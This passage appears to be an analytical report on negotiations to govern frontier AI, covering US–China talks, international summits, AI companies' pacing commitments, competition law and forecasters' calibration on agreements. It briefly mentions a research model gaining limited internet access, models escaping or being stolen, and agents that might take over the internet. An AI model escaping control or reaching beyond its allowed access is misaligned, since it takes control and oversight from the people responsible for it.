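Earlier hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. When American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not get through to their Chinese counterparts. The plan also leaves out companies, as Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore points out, and this may be the bigger gap. A developer is usually the first to learn that a model has escaped or been stolen, so a government can pass on a warning within hours only if the company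 has told it.

Singer would start with methods for testing models. Officials and scientists could compare how they organise teams that try to make a model misbehave, without sharing the prompts that work or any sensitive biology. Xi has offered joint work against misuse and abuse, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, and Bessent has spoken of a protocol to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Both governments want this kind of cooperation because it restrains third parties. Chinese models that anyone can download complicate it, because nobody can keep them from criminals.

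At the Security Council, Amodei proposed starting with bans that every country could accept, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to check each other's commitments. But a biological weapons ban would not limit the race to train stronger models, much as the limited test ban did not cover underground tests.

The two governments are closer on this question than they were in 2024. They see a way to deal with accidents and criminals, but neither has described a way to end the race itself.

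### Can Trump and Xi deliver?

Xi is in the stronger position. In practice he does not need a legislature's approval, and the H200 episode is good evidence that Beijing can make its technology companies give up something they want. He would find it harder to control models that Chinese companies have already released, and if the agencies' claim about distillation is right, he has so far chosen not to restrain the companies involved.

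Trump can set up an incident channel or a technical dialogue on his own authority. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and Trump's party has just lost ground in the midterm elections (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Any relaxation of chip controls would meet resistance from both parties in Congress, where a House committee has advanced a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have also disagreed over chips. Among companies, Amodei and Altman want international rules, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has questioned the need for them. The White House's September accord with developers is voluntary.

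Trump's statements are another difficulty. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, while Treasury Secretary Bessent was negotiating a channel with China. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt whether an arrangement made by Bessent would bind Trump. But Trump's record of hostility to regulation could also help him persuade sceptics to accept a limited deal more easily than a Democrat could.

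Trump and Xi both present their relationship as personal. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That may help them agree, but it gives each side less reason to rely on an agreement after Trump's term ends in January 2029. The conditions are reasonably good for a small arrangement that requires little of either side. The two sides do not look ready for limits on AI training, mainly because each thinks it is still gaining from the race.

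### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Many more governments take part in the AI summits, which require less of them. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on the dangers of the most capable models. South Korea and Britain held the second in May 2024, a week after the Geneva meeting. Ministers there went further by agreeing to work out thresholds beyond which a model would pose severe risks, and said they hoped to make progress before the next summit, in Paris.

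| Summit | Main subject of the text | Signatories | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Serious harm from frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 | United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access to AI's benefits | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | None among the largest powers |

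The Paris text contained no thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, for different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Some critics suspected that Britain was following the United States, which the British government denied.

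A year later in New Delhi, the United States, Britain and China all signed the summit's declaration. The American delegation told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI, but it could still sign because the declaration was voluntary and focused on spreading the technology.

Every summit has succeeded in producing a non-binding text, the second level of agreement. But on the main dispute, whether governments will restrain dangerous models, the series has gone backwards since Seoul. The number of signatures has grown as the texts have asked for less, as also happened in the votes on autonomous weapons. A forecaster relying on signature counts would have wrongly predicted progress on the thresholds.

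### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

The UN's work on AI began with a commitment by world leaders in September 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The resolution limits both bodies to civilian uses of AI. The panel is meant to summarise evidence without recommending particular policies, which makes it harder for a government to accuse the scientists of trying to set its policies.

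Even so, the United States voted against the panel's members when the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Paraguay was the only other state opposed, and 117 voted in favour. The Dialogue is at the first level of agreement, because governments have agreed only to meet yearly and talk. The panel has no level because it is not a negotiation, but it could help one, as the scientists who met in 1958 helped the test-ban talks to begin. The panel's co-chair, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, told the Security Council in September that the aim was AI that stays demonstrably under human control.

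In July 2026 China launched a separate group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It presented the group to poorer states as a way to share the technology. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way of denying technology to others. China made the same complaint in Geneva in 2024, and more governments now support it. The group may strengthen China's bargaining position, but it does not resolve China's disagreements with the United States.

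Britain wants to use the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027, for talks on AI. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", in which governments would commit themselves to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. So far it is a proposal, and nothing has been agreed. The G20 normally decides by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and Russia. In 2025, however, the other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg without the United States, which stayed away.

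Human oversight should be the easiest part, since Xi has endorsed it repeatedly and Bessent says Trump accepts it for military decisions. Disclosure and independent checks would be harder, because each government would have to reveal what its companies have got wrong. Disclosure depends heavily on the US–China incident channel. If the two governments agree on what counts as an incident, Britain could use their definition in the Compact. Otherwise, it would have to negotiate one among all the G20's members in a single year.

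## Negotiations among AI companies over slowing down

If governments will not limit AI training, AI companies could agree among themselves to slow down. Four American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI) build most of the strongest models, so a few executives could settle much of what a treaty would have to cover. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI publicly agreed. The companies have talked to each other but have announced no agreement on pace. So far, companies have slowed down only individually, for weeks at a time.

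### Are they negotiating?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test the most capable models across the industry. Other AI leaders endorsed the idea, but as of 19 August there was still no formal agreement to pause or slow down (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*).

Talks seem to have begun at about that time. On 16 September, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been in contact for several weeks. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described to his staff three proposals for pacing that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

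So the companies are discussing pace, but it is less clear that they are negotiating. Nobody has published a draft or said what a company would have to stop doing. The public has mostly seen leaders making separate statements:

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Statement | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" | Other leading developers must verifiably do the same |
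| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "We must slow the pace" | Some coordination needs government support |
| 12 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Promised only to match Anthropic on outside evaluators |
| 12 September | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | No commitment |
| Mid-September | Sam Altman | OpenAI will slow down without waiting for Congress | Pacing is not stopping |
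| 30 November | Dario Amodei | Pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" | Anthropic would stop if it decided AI could not be safe |

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the June offer from an Anthropic essay, and *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) collects the replies to Amodei. All three leaders could agree partly because "pacing" is as flexible a word as "instrument" was in the weapons talks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explains that companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Pacing, as he uses the word, does not mean halting training.

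### Why sincere offers produce no pause

Suppose two companies each promise to slow down if the other does. They keep their promises if both slow down, but also if neither does, because neither condition was met. The same problem arises in Gan's model of two racing countries, where each races if it expects the other to.

A hypothetical example shows how much trust a pause among four companies would require. Suppose each company values a joint slowdown at 10 and carrying on at 6, and gets nothing if it slows down while any rival carries on. Each would prefer the joint slowdown, but should slow down only if it thinks the chance that all three rivals will join is above 60%. If each company thinks each rival has an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all three join is 0.8 cubed, or about 51%, so all four carry on.

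If the chance is 85% for each rival, the chance for all three is 61%, which is just enough. A little more confidence could therefore start a slowdown. A smaller group could also start one, because with only one rival 80% would be enough.

The negotiations also depend on whom each company counts as a rival. In its June essay, Anthropic called for leading developers "in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions and for each to check that the others had stopped, so it could turn down a purely American deal without contradicting itself.

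A company that never meant to slow down could still offer to do so if its rivals did, confident that nobody would accept. Its actions before its rivals slow down are better evidence of its intentions. In 2023, an open letter that drew tens of thousands of signatures asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months, and none did.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February Anthropic dropped its earlier commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued in a June essay that pausing alone would change which company leads without creating the public deliberation that is missing. That may be right, but Anthropic replaced a promise it could keep by itself with one that depends on its competitors. According to The Next Web, the decision was one reason the Center for AI Safety organised a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

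OpenAI has twice paused some of its AI training without waiting for a rival to do the same. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a longer list of measures the company took after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and has since cut frontier training off from the live internet.

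Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted better security for the finished model and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as its developers intend.

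Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

A six-week delay may matter a great deal to a company's sales and its place in the race. But Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so it can presumably use what it learns in the later run. In the AI Futures Project's model, only about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, or two to three days, becomes a delay in what AI can do.

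Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable, as an experiment. Lifland expects this to matter more than the pretraining delay if Anthropic keeps it up as progress accelerates. His median estimate is that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by roughly two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months, assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. His ranges are wide, but the medians suggest that a rule delaying the use of new models in AI research would slow automation more than postponing one training run.

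The companies have come closest to matching each other's commitments in giving access to outside evaluators. In September Amodei promised to give evaluators access much like an employee's, without asking anyone else to go first, and Altman said within a day that OpenAI would do the same. Six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have such access at Anthropic, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. Amodei calls this way of raising standards a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company has to stay near the front to raise others' standards, which also makes them race faster.

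### Pressure from outside

Some of the pressure to slow down came from the companies' own staff. Employees of the leading developers signed an open letter asking for the ability to pace AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argued that companies and governments had to prepare for pacing in advance. The Hugging Face break-in in July then provided a concrete example of the risk. In September, Amodei wrote that a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

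On 29 September, 17 days after Altman's reply to Amodei, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

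On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Accord is a non-binding text, the second level of agreement, but its deadlines make it firmer than most texts at that level. It did not change the companies' positions on the main disputed point, how fast to develop AI.

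The companies' response on cryptography was narrower and quicker. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the government that their research had found weaknesses in cryptography, which protects data and communications. The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping with new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

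In both cases the companies accepted controls on how they work but kept the right to decide how fast they work. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty was a similar bargain.

### Competition law

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of such an agreement against the harm, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements among competitors to limit what they produce. Felstead thinks a court could treat a joint pause as one of these. Companies may not be able to defend a pause on safety grounds, since the Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger the public.

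The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. The risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to stop, larger if the companies all sign contracts with the same auditor, and largest if they sign with one another. To prove an illegal agreement, a plaintiff would need evidence of the same commitments and checks that would make a pause credible.

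Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that on 18 September, before any pact was signed, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs say that the companies made the agreement entirely in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they treat Amodei's request for a narrow waiver from competition law as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. If a court agrees, executives will have a reason to stop making statements like those in the table.

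The companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption. The administration called the request "moat-digging", or keeping competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Other lawyers doubt that the companies need an exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests.

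Competition law is a good explanation for the lack of a formal pact, but it does not explain well why there have been no long pauses, because any company may lawfully pause on its own. If the companies received an exemption from competition law and still made no deal, that would show the law had not been holding them back.

### Investors, verification and foreign rivals

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that a company in that position, and currently winning the race, should decide how fast the industry goes. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's filing for the sale disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. With such commitments, Anthropic can still release a model six weeks late, because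 it can go on selling the old ones, but a slowdown of a year or more would be much harder to explain to shareholders. Altman has admitted that the shift towards safety will have a cost, but thinks it is worth it to keep confidence in American developers.

Companies should find it easier than governments to check whether rivals are keeping their promises. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is an obvious candidate to do the checking, although this would closely resemble the shared-auditor scheme that worries lawyers. Even before this summer's incidents, the two companies had nearly agreed to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

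The companies would also have to agree on what to measure. Amodei wants to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, while Lifland would rather cap the computation that companies spend on AI research. Evaluators could check a cap by counting the computation used, but deciding whether a model is too capable for its safeguards takes judgement, and companies would probably judge their own models leniently.

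Competition from Chinese developers limits how long American developers could slow down together. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Unless China slows down too, American companies would lose their lead before gaining that much time. If they moved at half speed while Chinese developers kept to their present speed, a nine-month lead would last 18 months, but American models would be delayed by only nine months. The limit is probably looser in practice, because a follower slows down when the leader does, as in Gan's model.

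Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably a deal with China. He wants American companies to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious. Amodei puts more weight on what American companies and lawmakers can do, and wants to keep export controls on chips. If Lifland is right about how long the slowdown must last, an agreement among the companies alone would mostly give governments time to negotiate.

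### How company talks differ from talks between states

Four to six companies matter in these negotiations, compared with 128 states in the weapons talks. A chief executive can commit a company without a legislature's approval, which is why OpenAI could match a rival's promise in a day. The same authority makes such promises easy to withdraw, as Anthropic showed in February. The number of companies could also grow, because developers that release their models for anyone to download are only months behind.

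The biggest difference from international negotiations is that a government can impose terms on companies, while nobody can impose them on the United States or China. The AI Futures Project thinks Washington could already require American companies to pace their work, and could set this up quickly. Legislation would remove most of the competition-law problem, since a company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with its rivals. It would also assure each company that the others had to comply, which their conditional offers do not.

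Congress is not close to passing a law that would slow the companies down. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The administration also has a reason not to slow the companies down, because it wants to stay ahead of China. A decision in Washington could end a deadlock among the companies within weeks, but that decision depends partly on the same rivalry that holds up talks between governments.

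## Whether forecasters overpredict agreement

Practised forecasters probably overpredict agreements by a few percentage points. They tend to give unlikely events too high a chance, and a deal that ends a long deadlock is usually unlikely. But none of the main studies scores forecasts of agreements separately, and some groups of experts make the opposite mistake.

### Overconfidence is a different mistake

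An overconfident forecaster gives chances that are too close to 0% or 100%. If such a forecaster gives a treaty a 10% chance, the true chance is higher, so the forecaster has predicted too little agreement. An underconfident forecaster gives chances that are too close to 50%, so a treaty they put at 10% probably has a smaller chance.

When a treaty is unlikely, underconfident experts are the ones who will overpredict it, so evidence that experts are overconfident is not evidence that they overpredict treaties.

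### Events that could happen on any day

The best evidence of overprediction comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that awards points for accuracy. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) sorted 2,005 of the site's yes-or-no questions by hand. Of these, 775 had an answer due on a fixed date, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 were about events that could happen on any day before a deadline, such as Ukraine cutting the land bridge between Russia and Crimea before 2024. Most questions about agreements are of this second kind, because governments can sign whenever they like.

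Events that forecasters gave a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time when they had a fixed date, but only 17.1% of the time when their timing was open.

Hoga and Lehmann think the reason is impatience. Metaculus awards points soon after an event happens, but if nothing happens, forecasters have to wait until the deadline. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments will sign a treaty in time, and a forecaster values points now at one and a half times points at the deadline. The forecaster then gives a signature a weight of 0.3 (0.2 × 1.5) and no signature a weight of 0.8, so their best forecast is 0.3 out of 1.1, or about 27%. A higher forecast earns more if the treaty is signed and loses more if it isn't, but the loss comes later, when the forecaster cares less about it.

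By the same reasoning, we would expect forecasts to be too low when an event can be ruled out early but not confirmed early. A football team, for example, can be knocked out of the World Cup weeks before anyone wins it. Hoga and Lehmann found 197 questions like this, and forecasts on them were too low on average, though the pattern was less clear. Most of these questions were about competitions.

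The two main groups of questions also differed in subject. Elections accounted for a quarter of the forecasts on fixed-date questions but only 3% of those on open-timed ones. Hoga and Lehmann therefore reweighted the forecasts to balance the subjects. They also compared each of 202 active forecasters' records on the two kinds of question. They repeated the analysis using only each person's first forecast on a question, and again using only the last. A difference between the two kinds of question remained every time.

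Hoga and Lehmann conclude that these controls hardly change the result, but this holds only for high forecasts. Without the controls, open-timed events with a 10% forecast happened almost 4 percentage points less often than fixed-date events with the same forecast. With the controls, that gap shrinks to 0.3 points, while the gap at 90% stays at about 11 points. Treaty forecasts in a long deadlock are usually low, so an open date should inflate them much less than the figures without controls suggest.

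### A rough correction

The regression with all the controls gives one straight line for each kind of question. For fixed-date questions, the share of events that happen is 1.07 times the forecast, minus 0.05. Open-timed questions lower the slope by 0.13 and raise the constant by 0.01, which gives:

share that happen ≈ 0.94 × forecast − 0.04

For a forecast of 10%, the unrounded figures give 0.094 − 0.041, or about 5%. For 30% they give 0.281 − 0.041, or 24%.

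| Forecast | Open-timed event happens | Fixed-date event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| 30% | 24.0% | 26.9% |
| 50% | 42.8% | 48.3% |
| 70% | 61.5% | 69.6% |

A 10% forecast should fall by almost half whichever kind of question it answers. At that level, the main problem is that forecasters stay too close to 50%. Researchers often find this habit, and caution about risk partly explains it. The open date makes much difference only for events that forecasters think are fairly likely.

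The correction turns forecasts below about 4.4% into negative probabilities, so it can't be used for long shots. It describes individual forecasters, and a website's combined forecast may need a different adjustment. Half of the forecasts studied looked no more than 118 days ahead. Hoga and Lehmann expect the bias to be larger over longer periods, but they warn that its size may not carry over to other settings. For a five-year treaty forecast, the correction indicates the direction of the bias and, very roughly, its size.

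Impatience may also not be the whole cause. Forecasters gave a probability of about 79% to open-timed events that happened 70% of the time. For impatience alone to produce that gap, forecasters would have to value points earned early about 1.6 times as much as points earned at the deadline. That is a strong preference when the deadline is typically a few months away and the reward is mostly reputation.

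A tendency to answer yes is another possible cause, but it would also have raised forecasts on questions that can be settled early only with a no, and those forecasts were too low. A tendency to expect change is harder to rule out. Asked whether a ceasefire will last until June, someone who expects too much change will give too low a probability, just as an impatient person would.

The remedy for overprediction depends on its cause. Hoga and Lehmann would ask whether an event will have happened by a certain date, and award all the points on that date. This would remove the reward for impatience, but it would not correct forecasters who expect too many events to happen.

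### What security officials got wrong

Officials who take part in negotiations, or advise those who do, may be worse forecasters than regular Metaculus users. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 countries who were attending courses at four military colleges. Each person estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time.

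This is severe overconfidence. On these figures, an official's 10% chance of a treaty should be raised, whereas a 10% forecast on Metaculus should be lowered to about 5%. But only 2,546 of the judgments were forecasts. The rest concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials were even more overconfident about the future, although Friedman could not make the two sets of questions equally hard. Officials who guess wrongly about defence budgets may still know that treaties are rare, so the correction may not apply to treaty forecasts.

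Another experiment in the same study is more relevant to agreement. Half of the officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average estimates should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such pairs, the total averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% in 244 of them.

Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false. He thinks this may be one reason analysts overrate the chance of changes to the status quo. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that people overrate the probability of whatever statement they are asked about. "Will the talks produce a treaty by 2028?" should draw answers about five points too high, but so should "Will the talks still be without a treaty in 2028?" If people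 answer 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, subtracting five points from each gives a consistent forecast, with a 15% chance of a treaty and an 85% chance of none.

Officials can also improve quickly. Some spent two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants and then made more cautious and accurate judgments. People who get regular feedback, such as forecasters on websites, may therefore have already lost much of this overconfidence.

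Results from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament with mostly non-government volunteers, support that idea. Events its forecasters rated 80% likely happened 75% of the time, and those they rated 95% likely happened 85% of the time. For the officials, the figures were 55% and 62%. A US intelligence research agency chose the questions, which ranged from Russia's 2012 presidential election to North Korean nuclear tests. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 of these forecasts in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and found that rounding them into broad verbal categories such as "likely" made them less accurate, so a correction of a few points is worth making.

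### Cautious analysts

Some professional forecasters are not overconfident. David Mandel and Alan Barnes studied 1,514 forecasts from the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat and found them underconfident. In 2018, Friedman and his co-authors called the same forecasts "surprisingly well calibrated". Some scholars think professional cultures that discourage risk make analysts too cautious.

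This is good evidence that not all experts are overconfident, but it does not show that experts underpredict agreement. If an underconfident analyst gives an unlikely peace deal a 20% chance, the real chance is probably lower. Underconfidence would make the analyst underpredict an agreement only if it was already more likely than not, for example because the parties had settled everything except the signing date.

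Other studies of intelligence analysts have had mixed results. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons in American intelligence estimates and found that they were very overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 forecasts on various subjects and found overconfidence in some areas and underconfidence in others. Any correction should therefore be based on the forecaster's own record, or failing that on the record of people who do similar work, rather than being the same for all experts.

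### Forecasts over 25 years

Deadlocks can outlast most forecasting tournaments, but *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) used forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that could not be fully scored until 2022. Thirteen forecasters in the first round and 34 in the second estimated the chance that certain countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that certain borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

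The table compares the average forecast with what happened. A plus sign means that forecasters expected too much change.

| Years ahead | Nuclear status changed | Forecast error | Borders changed | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% of cases | +2 points | 10% of cases | −3 points |
| 10 | 10% | 0 | 13% | −1 point |
| 25 | 12% | +6 points | 23% | −3 points |

The same forecasters, using the same scale, expected too many new nuclear powers and too few new borders, so they did not overestimate change in general. Specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less than other forecasters did, so they were not exaggerating the importance of their own field. Specialists did no better than other forecasters on borders.

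Forecasters did see that some borders were more fragile than others. Over five years, the non-specialists gave an average probability of 37% to the border changes that happened and 4% to those that did not, while the specialists gave 28% and 3%. Both groups still thought in 1997 that the changes that happened were, on average, unlikely.

These results rest on very few events. Only nine of the 40 borders or states changed over 25 years, and three of the nine involved Ethiopia. The average forecast was about 20%, so if two of the nine changes had not happened, the forecasters would have expected slightly too much change instead of too little. The forecasters also worked fast, at about one country a minute, and could not give a probability between 0% and 10%. About 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose countries where change was plausible, and they warn against drawing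 general conclusions.

Another of their findings is more relevant to long deadlocks. If an event has a 10% chance of happening within five years and the rate stays the same, it has a 41% chance of happening within 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41). Forecasters who gave at least 10% for five years mostly raised their forecasts for later dates by less than a constant rate implies. Someone can therefore overpredict agreement in the next few years and underpredict it over a generation. A forecaster who gives a treaty a 10% chance by 2031 and only 20% by 2051 should be able to explain why the yearly chance of agreement will fall.

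### The Ukraine ceasefire questions

Forecasts of specific agreements are a more direct test than forecasts about borders or bombs, and crowds have made many forecasts of a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. These forecasts look accurate at first. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, the crowd forecast when the two sides would agree to a lasting ceasefire. The correct answer was "Not before 20 July 2025", and the crowd's final forecasts for the three earlier periods were 1%, 1% and 4%.

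The RAND Forecasting Initiative, the research organisation's forecasting site, has a similar record. On its question *When will a bilateral ceasefire or peace agreement in the Russo-Ukraine conflict* (2025), 121 people made 862 forecasts from March 2025 to the end of the year. By early December, the crowd gave a ceasefire before 2026 a 2% chance, and none came.

But these forecasts date from the last weeks of each question, when almost anyone could see that no ceasefire was near. Forecasts made well before the deadline are a better test. Manifold's *Will Russia and Ukraine announce a ceasefire*, a question about a truce of at least 28 days before October 2025, cited a Metaculus forecast with a median date of 18 November 2025. Those forecasters thought a ceasefire by that day was about as likely as not, but none had happened by then.

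That was a miss, but a calibrated forecaster misses half of all such dates, and the Metaculus correction would have lowered the 50% only to about 43%. A series of misses about one war also proves little. If a ceasefire had a 20% chance in each of five successive quarters, the war would still outlast all five about one time in three, and a forecaster who gave the correct odds would look too optimistic. A fair test would need early forecasts for dozens of separate conflicts.

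The rules of a question can also make forecasters look too optimistic. One question on Good Judgment Open counted only a ceasefire that covered all of Ukraine. A 15-day truce later extended by another 15 days would not qualify, because the parties had to agree on the full length at the start. Forecasters who have the ordinary meaning of "ceasefire" in mind will give this question too high a probability.

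### Which questions get asked

Forecasters can be accurate even if most of the agreements they are asked about never happen. If they correctly gave each of 100 treaties a 10% chance, about 90 would fail. A critic could make them look foolish by listing those 90 failures, even though their forecasts were right. The number of failed deals depends on how many unlikely deals people discussed, so it doesn't show whether forecasters are biased.

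The people who run prediction sites also have reasons to ask about unlikely events. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* counts 2,821 questions about risks on Kalshi and Polymarket, two sites where people bet on events. Geopolitics is the largest category, and 199 of the questions cover conflicts by the day or the week. A question such as whether Pakistan will strike India by Friday will nearly always end in "no". The rarity of such events among the questions therefore reflects what the question writers chose to ask, and is a poor basis for judging forecasters.

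Researchers can introduce the opposite error by scoring questions too soon. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 treaties a 20% chance of being signed before 2030. By the end of 2026, governments have signed eight, and the other 92 questions are still open. A researcher who scores only the eight settled questions will find that all of those treaties were signed, so the forecasters will look far too pessimistic. Leaving unfinished deadlocks out of an average is the same mistake. Hoga and Lehmann dropped 35 questions to avoid it.

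Friedman's paired questions most cleanly separate people's bias from the choice of questions, because both groups of officials judged the same fact. Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster with that person's own record, which accounts for differences between people but not between questions. About a quarter of the open-timed events in their data happened. Binding treaties between rivals are probably much rarer, and if forecasters do not fully allow for this, their treaty forecasts need a larger reduction than the formula gives.

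### "Nothing ever happens"

Some people go further and treat every forecast of change as too high. Their slogan, "nothing ever happens", began as an internet joke, and people now bet on it. Polymarket's *Nothing Ever Happens* contract for July 2025 paid out only if none of five events took place that month, including a ceasefire in Ukraine, a nuclear deal between the United States and Iran, and the removal of Xi Jinping. If each event had an independent 5% chance, at least one would happen in about 23% of such months. A forecast that nothing will happen is therefore more likely to be right about one negotiation than about a long list of them.

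In frozen conflicts, a forecaster who said "no ending this year" every time would have been right about 98% of the time and would have missed every ending. The squared-error score that Tetlock and colleagues mainly use adds almost no penalty for a forecast of 0% instead of 2%, while a logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a 0% forecast of something that then happens. A person who needs to prepare for an agreement, or for the collapse of talks, has good reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

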